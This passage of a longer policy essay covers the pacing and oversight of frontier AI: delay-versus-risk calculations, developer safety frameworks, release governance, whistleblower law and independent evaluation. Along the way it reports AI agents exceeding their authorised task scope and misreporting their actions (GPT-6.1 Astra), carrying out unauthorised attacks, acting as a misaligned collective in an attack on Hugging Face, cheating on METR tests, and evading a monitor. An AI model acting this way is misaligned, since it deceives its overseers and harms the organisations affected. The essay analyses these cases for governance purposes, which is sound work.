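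The gap also depends on who bears the losses from delay. If the developer bore a tenth of both kinds of loss, it would compare 10 with 5 and choose to delay, just as society would. But a company that waits loses sales and perhaps its lead. Some of what it loses goes to its rivals, so society may lose less from the delay than the company does. However, customers and patients who would have benefited from the AI also lose out, and the company bears only part of that loss.

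The developer's best reply is that outsiders may undercount the benefits of speed, because people will blame a regulator for a disaster it allowed but may never notice a cure that arrived two years late. Suppose society loses 150 from delay, and both the developer and the overseer count only 50 of it. The developer still bears only 100 of the 1,000.

| Chance of failure | Loss to society from proceeding | Loss to society from delay | Developer chooses | Overseer chooses | Who is wrong, and by how much |
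|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 150 | Proceed | Proceed | Neither |
| 10% | 100 | 150 | Proceed | Delay | Overseer, by 50 |
| 30% | 300 | 150 | Proceed | Delay | Developer, by 150 |
| 60% | 600 | 150 | Delay | Delay | Neither |

The reply is therefore correct for some decisions, because this overseer makes society worse off when the chance of failure is 10%. But society loses about 100 from the overseer's worst mistake, which occurs when the risk is just over 5%, and about 350 from the developer's, which occurs when the risk is just under 50%. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad and the developer's share stayed at 100, society would lose about 4,850 from the developer's worst mistake and still about 100 from the overseer's.

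The comparison reverses if the loss to society from a delay is really 1,000. Proceeding would then be right at any chance of failure below 100%, and the overseer's mistakes could be as large as 950. So the case for outside authority is strong where the possible harm greatly exceeds the loss from delay, and weak for an ordinary product update, where the two are similar. An overseer that can block a project should have to publish the figure it assumed for the loss from delay, so that the developer and others can challenge it.

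### Extinction, lost benefits and the interests of the AI

Some losses are so large or so unusual that expected-loss calculations fail. The published values that Barrett and Baum cite for preventing extinction range from $600 trillion to infinity. With an infinite value, a 10% risk and a 0.5% risk both have an infinite expected loss, so the first decision rule gives the same result for both.

One possible fix, minimising the probability of extinction and ignoring every other consideration, would justify spending almost everything to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. It also wouldn't clearly favour giving up superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence might prevent extinction from other causes, such as a pandemic.

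Barrett and Baum prefer to avoid the problem by using cost-effectiveness analysis. Society has limited resources however much is at stake, so it can ask how to get the most safety from them. This helps divide a budget but not set its size. It can be more useful to find the values at which the decision changes, because people who cannot agree on an exact value for a catastrophe might still agree on a range. In the first table, the long delay has the lowest total if a catastrophe is valued at between $165 trillion and $2,000 trillion. Safety research alone is better below that range, and giving up superintelligence is better above it.

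Barrett and Baum note that if superintelligence solved society's problems, the benefits could be worth at least as much as preventing extinction. This is a serious objection to giving up superintelligence permanently, but a much weaker one to delaying it, since people get the benefits only if the project goes well. Suppose each year of waiting loses 1% of the benefits, and waiting lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%. A delay of up to eight years would then increase the expected benefits, even if the loss of those benefits were the only harm counted from extinction.

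That calculation leaves out how the benefits are shared. Somebody who dies of a curable disease in the third year of the delay loses far more than 3%. The calculation also assumes that waiting lowers the risk, which may not be true if a less careful competitor keeps developing the technology.

Superintelligence could also have interests of its own. Barrett and Baum write that if it is sentient, its preferences or experiences arguably ought to count in the decision. They consider whether it could be sentient a very difficult question and do not try to answer it. The answer could affect several options, because confining an AI or shutting it down might harm it, and the tables above leave out that harm.

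Adding the AI's welfare to everyone else's could produce an answer that few people would accept. If a superintelligence killed everyone and then enjoyed an enormously long and happy existence, the total might be higher than if humanity had survived. An overseer can avoid this by keeping the objectives separate, as some of the methods Barrett and Baum mention allow. It could first reject every option that puts too many human lives at risk, then consider the AI's welfare when choosing among the rest. Delay has the advantage of giving researchers more time to study whether such an AI would be sentient before anyone creates one.

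## What companies can decide about their own work

A government can order a company to stop training a model, and an outside overseer can demand changes to the training, but only the company can make those changes. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while its engineers isolated the training systems, expanded monitoring and raised the alignment standards for its models. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August.

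Developers can also act sooner than anyone else. An overseer could match OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts only if it had its own people on site and the authority to stop the work.

Developers can also see more, but they do not always look. OpenAI's staff had several warnings of the Hugging Face attack but failed to connect them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would keep central logs of all critical development work. It would use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from its published principles. The plan is sensible, but Anthropic's need for it means that the company does not yet know everything that happens on its own computers.

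### From danger tests to the board

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has thresholds for four dangers. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could commit sabotage and make a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers automated research and matters most for superintelligence.

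Anthropic counts the research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also counts the threshold as crossed if two years of normal AI progress happen in one and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the speedup. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by nine, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9).

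Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic said in the autumn of 2026 that it had met this threshold. Meeting it did not oblige Anthropic to stop. For each threshold, the company has one list of measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding list it recommends to the whole industry. Under the recommendations for automated research, a developer should make a strong case that even a powerful state could not steal its models and cause a catastrophe with them, and that even its own chief executive could not misuse them. Anthropic says of its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it has made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

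Anthropic's policy was stricter until February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, Semafor reported. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Outsiders could tell whether the company had kept the old pledge, whereas now they have to argue about whether its judgement was reasonable.

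In Anthropic's defence, a fixed trigger is only as reliable as the test used to check it. According to the company's version history, by February, showing that a model had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Staff who wanted to continue could have interpreted the results favourably. Even so, a developer can change rules it wrote itself. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, although several of the changes were small.

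Developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's test results and safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's risk reports go further by assessing the overall risk, the marginal risk (how much the company's own models add), and the reasons for continuing. Anthropic can state in a risk report that the industry as a whole is taking too much risk, and proceed anyway. A government could learn a lot from such an admission, but the report itself would not make anyone safer.

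If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because its models add little to the existing risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the decision. An extra check makes sense here because small additions to risk can add up quickly.

### Who can overrule a release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks, but they differ on who makes the final decision. For each company, the table uses the most recent published rules that clearly set out who signs off, some of which date from 2024 and 2025.

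| Developer | Who decides on a release | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer (2024 policy) | The board, plus the Long-Term Benefit Trust in the special case above |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group (April 2025 framework) | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation |
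| Google DeepMind | A governance body inside Google, which must find the safety argument adequate (September 2025 framework) | The management and board of Alphabet, Google's parent company |

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Its main power is to elect directors, and in 2023 Anthropic expected it to elect a majority of the board within four years. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trustees the right to request outside reviews of its risk reports, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. These powers give the trustees information, but none lets them veto an ordinary release. Because replacing a director takes longer than launching a model, trustees who objected to a release would have to rely on the current directors to stop it.

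The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has more direct authority. It appoints and can remove the company's directors. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. However, most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time, and people who have approved a business plan may find it awkward to block its main product.

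Google DeepMind has no comparable trust or foundation. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the shareholder votes, so they could in principle insist on either caution or speed, even if every other investor objected.

### OpenAI's Preparedness team and GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times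 did not withdraw its story.

The two accounts overlap, since OpenAI did not dispute that it had given responsibility for different risks to senior staff in existing teams. This could be an improvement, because a central risk team may write warnings that the engineers never read. But it could also make several safeguards fail at once for the same reason, if the people who assess a danger answer to managers with a product to ship. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) gave further cause for concern. It reported that several people had left the safety and alignment teams as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

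OpenAI acted more cautiously in the same period than its reorganisation might suggest. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also began to run an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use. Crossing the critical threshold delayed the release but did not prevent it. Four weeks after the announcement, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated critical, and limited the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

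OpenAI had planned to put the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had cancelled the launch. Jain said the new model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and one on reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

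OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was expensive but good, because no company should release an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. The journalist Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that the decision came just before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The decision also showed that the reorganised safety staff could still stop a launch and that a named official would explain why.

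But a comparison with the previous model is a weak test. On the day the news broke, Britain's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra, already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the one it had shelved, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Jackson objects that outsiders have to trust the company both to fix such a model and to contain it in the meantime. OpenAI's agents had recently accessed Australian government medical data, and the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks.

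### Amodei's plan to slow down

Two weeks before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. One reason he gave in his essay of 12 September was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had behaved like a devoted collective. He feared that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

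He did not support earlier proposals for a pause, starting in 2023, because researchers could learn little about deception or loss of control from the weak models of that time. He wrote that studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do deceive, cheat and hack, so he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a better argument for slowing down now than for slowing down in general. If researchers always learn more from more capable models, the same reasoning will always give them a reason to build the next one before slowing down.

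Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

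Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), another Associated Press story. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also agreed that development needed to slow down. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed too, but Trent suspects that slowing development at the frontier would protect the companies already there. Anthropic has since started working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord has recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry.

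On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse. Constantin reports that more than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

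Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future ones. Amodei wants Congress to impose a similar speed limit on everyone, alongside rules on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and the pace of development. He proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Anthropic calls its shorter version an experiment that it may extend. The difference also shows roughly how much competition shortens the wait, since the company is prepared to wait four to six times as long if its rivals have to wait too.

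### Why neither company wants to slow down alone

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two companies, A and B, must each choose whether to slow down or race. Each would be worth 10 if both slowed down. A company that races adds a risk of catastrophe that lowers each company's value by 4, and if it races alone, it also takes business worth 6 from the other.

| | B slows down | B races |
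|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 12 |
| **A races** | A gets 12, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore gets 2 more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 10 if both had slowed down. This can happen even if neither company is greedy or wrong about the danger.

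A company gains by racing because the business at stake, 6, is larger than its own share of the risk it adds, 4. If customers were slower to switch, so that only 3 of business moved, slowing down would be the better choice whatever the other company did. It would also be the better choice if each company's share of the added risk rose from 4 to 7, for instance because its managers learned that the danger was greater than they had thought. A fine or legal liability of more than 2 for racing would have the same effect, but a fine of 1 would make racing slightly less profitable without changing the decision.

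Amodei's "race to the top" is meant to reduce the commercial reward for carelessness. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own recollection, but it is plausible because experienced researchers are scarce and expensive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks even the best current practice is woefully inadequate, so the improvement in safety does not make up for the added racing.

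A promise to slow down does not solve the problem in the table, because each company gains by breaking it. Promises work better when the companies face the same choice every month and can check on each other. A company that cheats gains 2 a month until its rival notices and starts racing too, after which it loses 8 a month compared with keeping the agreement. Four months of undetected cheating would gain it 8, which it would lose in the first month after discovery. This is a strong argument for inspectors who can spot cheating quickly. The argument fails if a few months of racing could give one company a permanent lead, which recursive self-improvement might make possible.

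By the table's numbers, no company would ever slow down alone, but two did in 2026. In August OpenAI paused some of its work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November Anthropic delayed its next models, the day after Google DeepMind had credited AI self-improvement for recent progress with Gemini. Both companies seem to care more about the risk, or to fear less for their business, than the table's invented numbers imply. But their delays were short. Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-month delay would probably be much harder to make alone.

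More competitors make the problem worse. If A and B both slow down, a third company can take business from each of them. Jackson expects the pressure to be greatest on companies that are behind, and he includes Google, SpaceXAI and Meta among them. Anthropic gave a related reason for abandoning its old pledge. If careful developers pause, it argued, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument could be right, but any company in the race could use it to justify almost anything.

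### Whether competition law stands in the way

A joint promise by companies to slow down might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and agreeing to delay new products looks a lot like agreeing to restrict supply. Good intentions are not a dependable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court did not accept the claim that competition itself was harmful as a justification for the ban.

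Each company can still slow down on its own, invite evaluators in and publish what it learns about safety. Common technical standards usually carry less legal risk than an agreement on dates, though the risk depends heavily on what the companies tell each other while writing them. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Amodei made a narrower, compatible point, that some forms of coordination on pace are legally difficult and need government support.

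Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Wariness is reasonable because companies that meet privately to discuss how fast to release models are also discussing prices and market share. But antitrust law does make it harder for companies to agree to wait, which is the one agreement that the payoff table supports. A statute requiring every developer to wait would avoid this problem because companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal with each other. The statute would also bind companies that never wanted to slow down.

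### The company as its own judge

The best argument for leaving these decisions with developers is that nobody else understands the systems as well or can react as fast. An uninformed regulator could even increase the risk, for example by halting a safety test at the wrong moment. This argument is strongest for technical decisions during an emergency. It is much weaker for the decision to start training a larger model, because a company plans that for months and outsiders would have time to study it.

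In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the technology critic Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was then winning the race and about to hold its initial public offering (IPO). In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Anthropic has since gone public, but OpenAI said in September that it would not do so in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts.

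Investors do not always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the six-week delay. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders who accept six weeks may not accept a year. Jackson saw signs in September that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. A board has less freedom to be careful when the company is falling behind or running out of money, which is also when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

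Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Anthropic's policy is closer to Karpf's position than to self-government. It recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

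## What individual researchers and employees can do

Boards, evaluators and regulators depend on people inside a company to tell them what is going on, and those people usually know first. For example, some OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board roughly eight weeks before the public heard of the Hugging Face attack. A visiting inspector would probably not have known to ask about the message board unless an employee mentioned it.

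Employees can also act on what they know. Their options range from changing projects, which carries little personal risk, to resigning in public, which can end their careers.

### Choosing projects and recording objections

A researcher can decline to work on making models more capable, or move to work that makes them safer. The effect depends on how easily the company can replace them. If it can fill the post in three months, one refusal delays the work by three months at most. Someone with rare skills can cause a longer delay and can use those skills in safety research. The researcher usually gives up little, perhaps some pay or a faster promotion.

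Someone who stays on a project can put an objection in writing, saying what they expect to go wrong and what evidence would change their mind. This rarely stops the work, and it may annoy a manager. But if something goes wrong, investigators can see who knew about the danger and who overruled the warning. A company that keeps these objections can also compare them with what happened and learn whose warnings to take seriously. An overseer could ask companies to include the objections in the record whenever they start or restart a risky test.

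### The warnings that OpenAI's executives received

Reporting a concern to senior managers can change a decision quickly, if they listen. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes two employees who emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, argues that the company should replace its management.

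OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. He also said OpenAI had slowed some of its research and needed to improve faster. Independent security researchers told the newspaper that they had also struggled to get the company's attention. They had found flaws that exposed staff messages, source code and users' conversations with ChatGPT. Pusateri said OpenAI acts immediately on such reports.

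OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have given warning of the breach, which supports the two employees on the main point. In the executives' defence, they probably received other warnings that came to nothing and that the press didn't report. But executives should respond to false alarms by keeping checks quick and simple, rather than by dismissing warnings. Suppose staff send 20 warnings and only one is right. If missing that one would do 100 times as much harm as checking one warning, it is worth checking all 20.

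The employees had taken their concern to people who also wanted the models released on time. Within OpenAI, they could next have gone to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Going to directors can get a decision reversed, but the employee may have to keep working for the managers they bypassed.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Employees can also talk to outside evaluators, and for some this is part of the job. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The three were Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack; Mikita Balesni, who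 had worked on OpenAI's own investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

All three dispute the charge. The table gives their accounts from their public letter and posts, as reported in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
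|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not act on her request to remove it |

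Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that, according to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three also deny leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site.

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

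Both sides could be partly right, because a person can do valuable safety work and still mishandle information. Wang's account does not involve METR, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim that the problem went "beyond" the work with an evaluator. But that wording implies that the work was presumably part of the problem, and Korbak says nobody has told him which conversation broke the rules. Outsiders cannot resolve the dispute without the investigation file.

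According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, the researchers addressed their letter to three bodies at OpenAI: the Mission Advisory Council, the Safety Advisory Group, and the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is well placed to read the file and question everybody involved. In the letter, they also urged OpenAI to ensure its models can still be monitored and to keep its promise to let evaluators work inside the company. An internal memo said that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and does not fire people for raising concerns.

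Even if OpenAI was right to fire the three employees, staff who do not know what their colleagues did wrong will probably avoid anything that looks similar, including frank conversations with evaluators. OpenAI could reduce this effect by explaining which rules the three broke, without publishing the evidence. An overseer could also require a written agreement on what a company's contact may tell an evaluator, and an independent review before the company dismisses that person.

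### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that these laws are little help to someone worried about a danger that is still legal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap. It protects frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The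 law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of one incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage.

| Disclosure | Does SB 53 protect it? |
|---|---|
| A safety researcher tells the attorney general about a catastrophic danger | Yes |
| A safety researcher tells their manager about the same danger | Yes |
| A safety researcher tells an outside evaluator or a journalist | No |
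| A safety researcher reports a smaller danger that does not violate SB 53 | No |
| A contractor, or an engineer with no safety duties, tells the attorney general about a catastrophic danger | No |

The third row matters most for the OpenAI case. Conversations with METR would not count as protected reports, although any qualifying warnings the researchers gave their managers could. The last row leaves out many people who might see a problem first, such as an engineer who notices strange server traffic.

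Developers may not punish anyone for making a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Placing this burden on the developer could help employees, because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. A former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI has sued in California, saying the company fired him for repeatedly raising safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

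SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, to give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. A warning could therefore reach the board even if executives ignored it, but it might arrive too late. Only two weeks passed between the alert that OpenAI's staff set aside on 27 June and the start of the attack on Hugging Face.

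Several other laws help in particular cases. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job who tell a government agency or a manager about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. Federal trade-secret law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Companies also may not use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which could matter if a developer misleads investors about safety. The European Union's whistleblower rules protect some disclosures to the public, for instance when the person reasonably believes there is an imminent danger. As of August 2026, federal protection specifically for AI whistleblowers was still only a proposal in Congress.

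Outside these exceptions, an employee who reveals confidential information can lose their job and be sued. Most disclosures to journalists carry this risk, as do disclosures to evaluators that go beyond what the company allows. An employee who is unsure should talk to a lawyer before sending anything, because the law may protect sending a document to the attorney general even if giving it to a reporter would breach the employee's contract.

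### Going public and resigning

Employees who speak publicly can influence people who would never see an internal report. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). SB 53 did not adopt this protection. A fair objection to it is that an employee may wrongly conclude that a process has failed when managers have investigated and disagreed.

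One of the signatories was Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Few people could afford that risk, so the worried employees who speak publicly are probably a wealthier or unusually determined minority.

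Employees are safer speaking as a group, because a company can easily dismiss one critic but not hundreds of engineers it needs. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development at the frontier. The letter used the word "pacing", which the three dismissed researchers say Wang coined, and Dario Amodei used the same term for his plan in September. The staff deserve only part of the credit, because the attack had also alarmed executives, but they had made the proposal familiar before he adopted it.

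Resigning can draw even more attention. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September and warned that AI could escape human control. His letter received more than 100 million views within days and led three senators with very different views on AI to back the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The speaker of New York's city council then asked him to testify while members considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

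Well-known researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before Coxon, but his timing helped because he spoke weeks after agents had attacked real organisations. A resignation works only once, because the person loses their access and what they know goes out of date within months. The company may also replace them with somebody less worried.

Refusing a particular task can have a more direct effect, especially if only a few people know how to do it and all of them refuse. Employees may lose this power if AI systems can do most of the work of building their successors, because a company will then need fewer people to cooperate. Fewer people will also be close enough to the work to notice a problem. Overseers who rely on employees to report problems should therefore set up protected channels for them while companies still need those employees.

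### Deciding what to publish

Researchers also affect risk through what they publish. Barrett and Baum advise withholding information from general publication if it is not obvious, not easily available elsewhere, and useful to someone who means harm or who could cause serious harm by accident. They note that people in security-sensitive government work typically follow similar rules. They also want researchers to describe their methods well enough for others to examine and use them.

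These aims conflict when the evidence for a claim is itself dangerous to share. Suppose a researcher claims that a new training method doubles the speed of AI research. Other people need to know the method to check the claim, but a careless developer could use the method to speed up its own work. METR's report on Anthropic had this problem, and readers got the conclusions without much of the evidence.

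The third condition is also very broad when applied to superintelligence. Every frontier developer could cause serious harm by accident, so almost any new way of making models more capable might qualify for secrecy. The second condition limits this somewhat, because withholding a method may gain only a few months if competitors are that close behind. Those months could still be valuable if safety researchers use them.

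Researchers can often publish a finding without the details needed to reproduce it. If a test showed an agent evading its monitor, they could publish how often this happened, on which tasks and how they measured it, but give the exact technique only to a few trusted reviewers. The reviewers could then publish whether they had reproduced the result. This works only if someone other than the developer chooses at least some of the reviewers.

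The three conditions concern danger, so they don't justify withholding a result that merely embarrasses the company. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what its researchers could publish about risk, and described a "chilling effect". OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. A company could guard against such influence by having a safety reviewer record which conditions each withheld passage meets, and by letting the researcher appeal to somebody outside the communications department.

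## What independent evaluators, auditors and funders can do

A developer that will not publish the evidence behind a claim can let outsiders examine it and publish their conclusions. The value of those conclusions depends on what evidence the outsiders saw and which question they set out to answer. They can test a model, review a company's argument that its models are safe enough, or audit whether the company follows its own rules. Funders are also needed to pay for this work and for safety research that no company would fund.

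| Job | Question | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What can the model do, and how does it behave? | The model with and without its safeguards, its written reasoning, and enough time |
| Reviewing a risk argument | Does the evidence support the company's conclusion? | The unredacted argument, the data behind it, and staff who can answer questions |
| Auditing a company | Does the company do what it promised? | Logs, decision records and staff, for as long as the promise lasts |
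| Funding safety research | Which questions does anybody study? | None for the funder, though the researchers may need models and computing power |

A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. Its model might pass every test while its staff ignore the rules for monitoring it.

### Testing a model

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the finished model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw written reasoning. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that it completes half of the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, so the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving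 those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. So even in the job that needs the least access, METR depended on the company for some of its best evidence.

METR found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, and would probably notice worse misbehaviour too. A later model that misbehaved less could be more worrying, since it might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR wrote that nobody can settle whether this has happened with a traditional test before release, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

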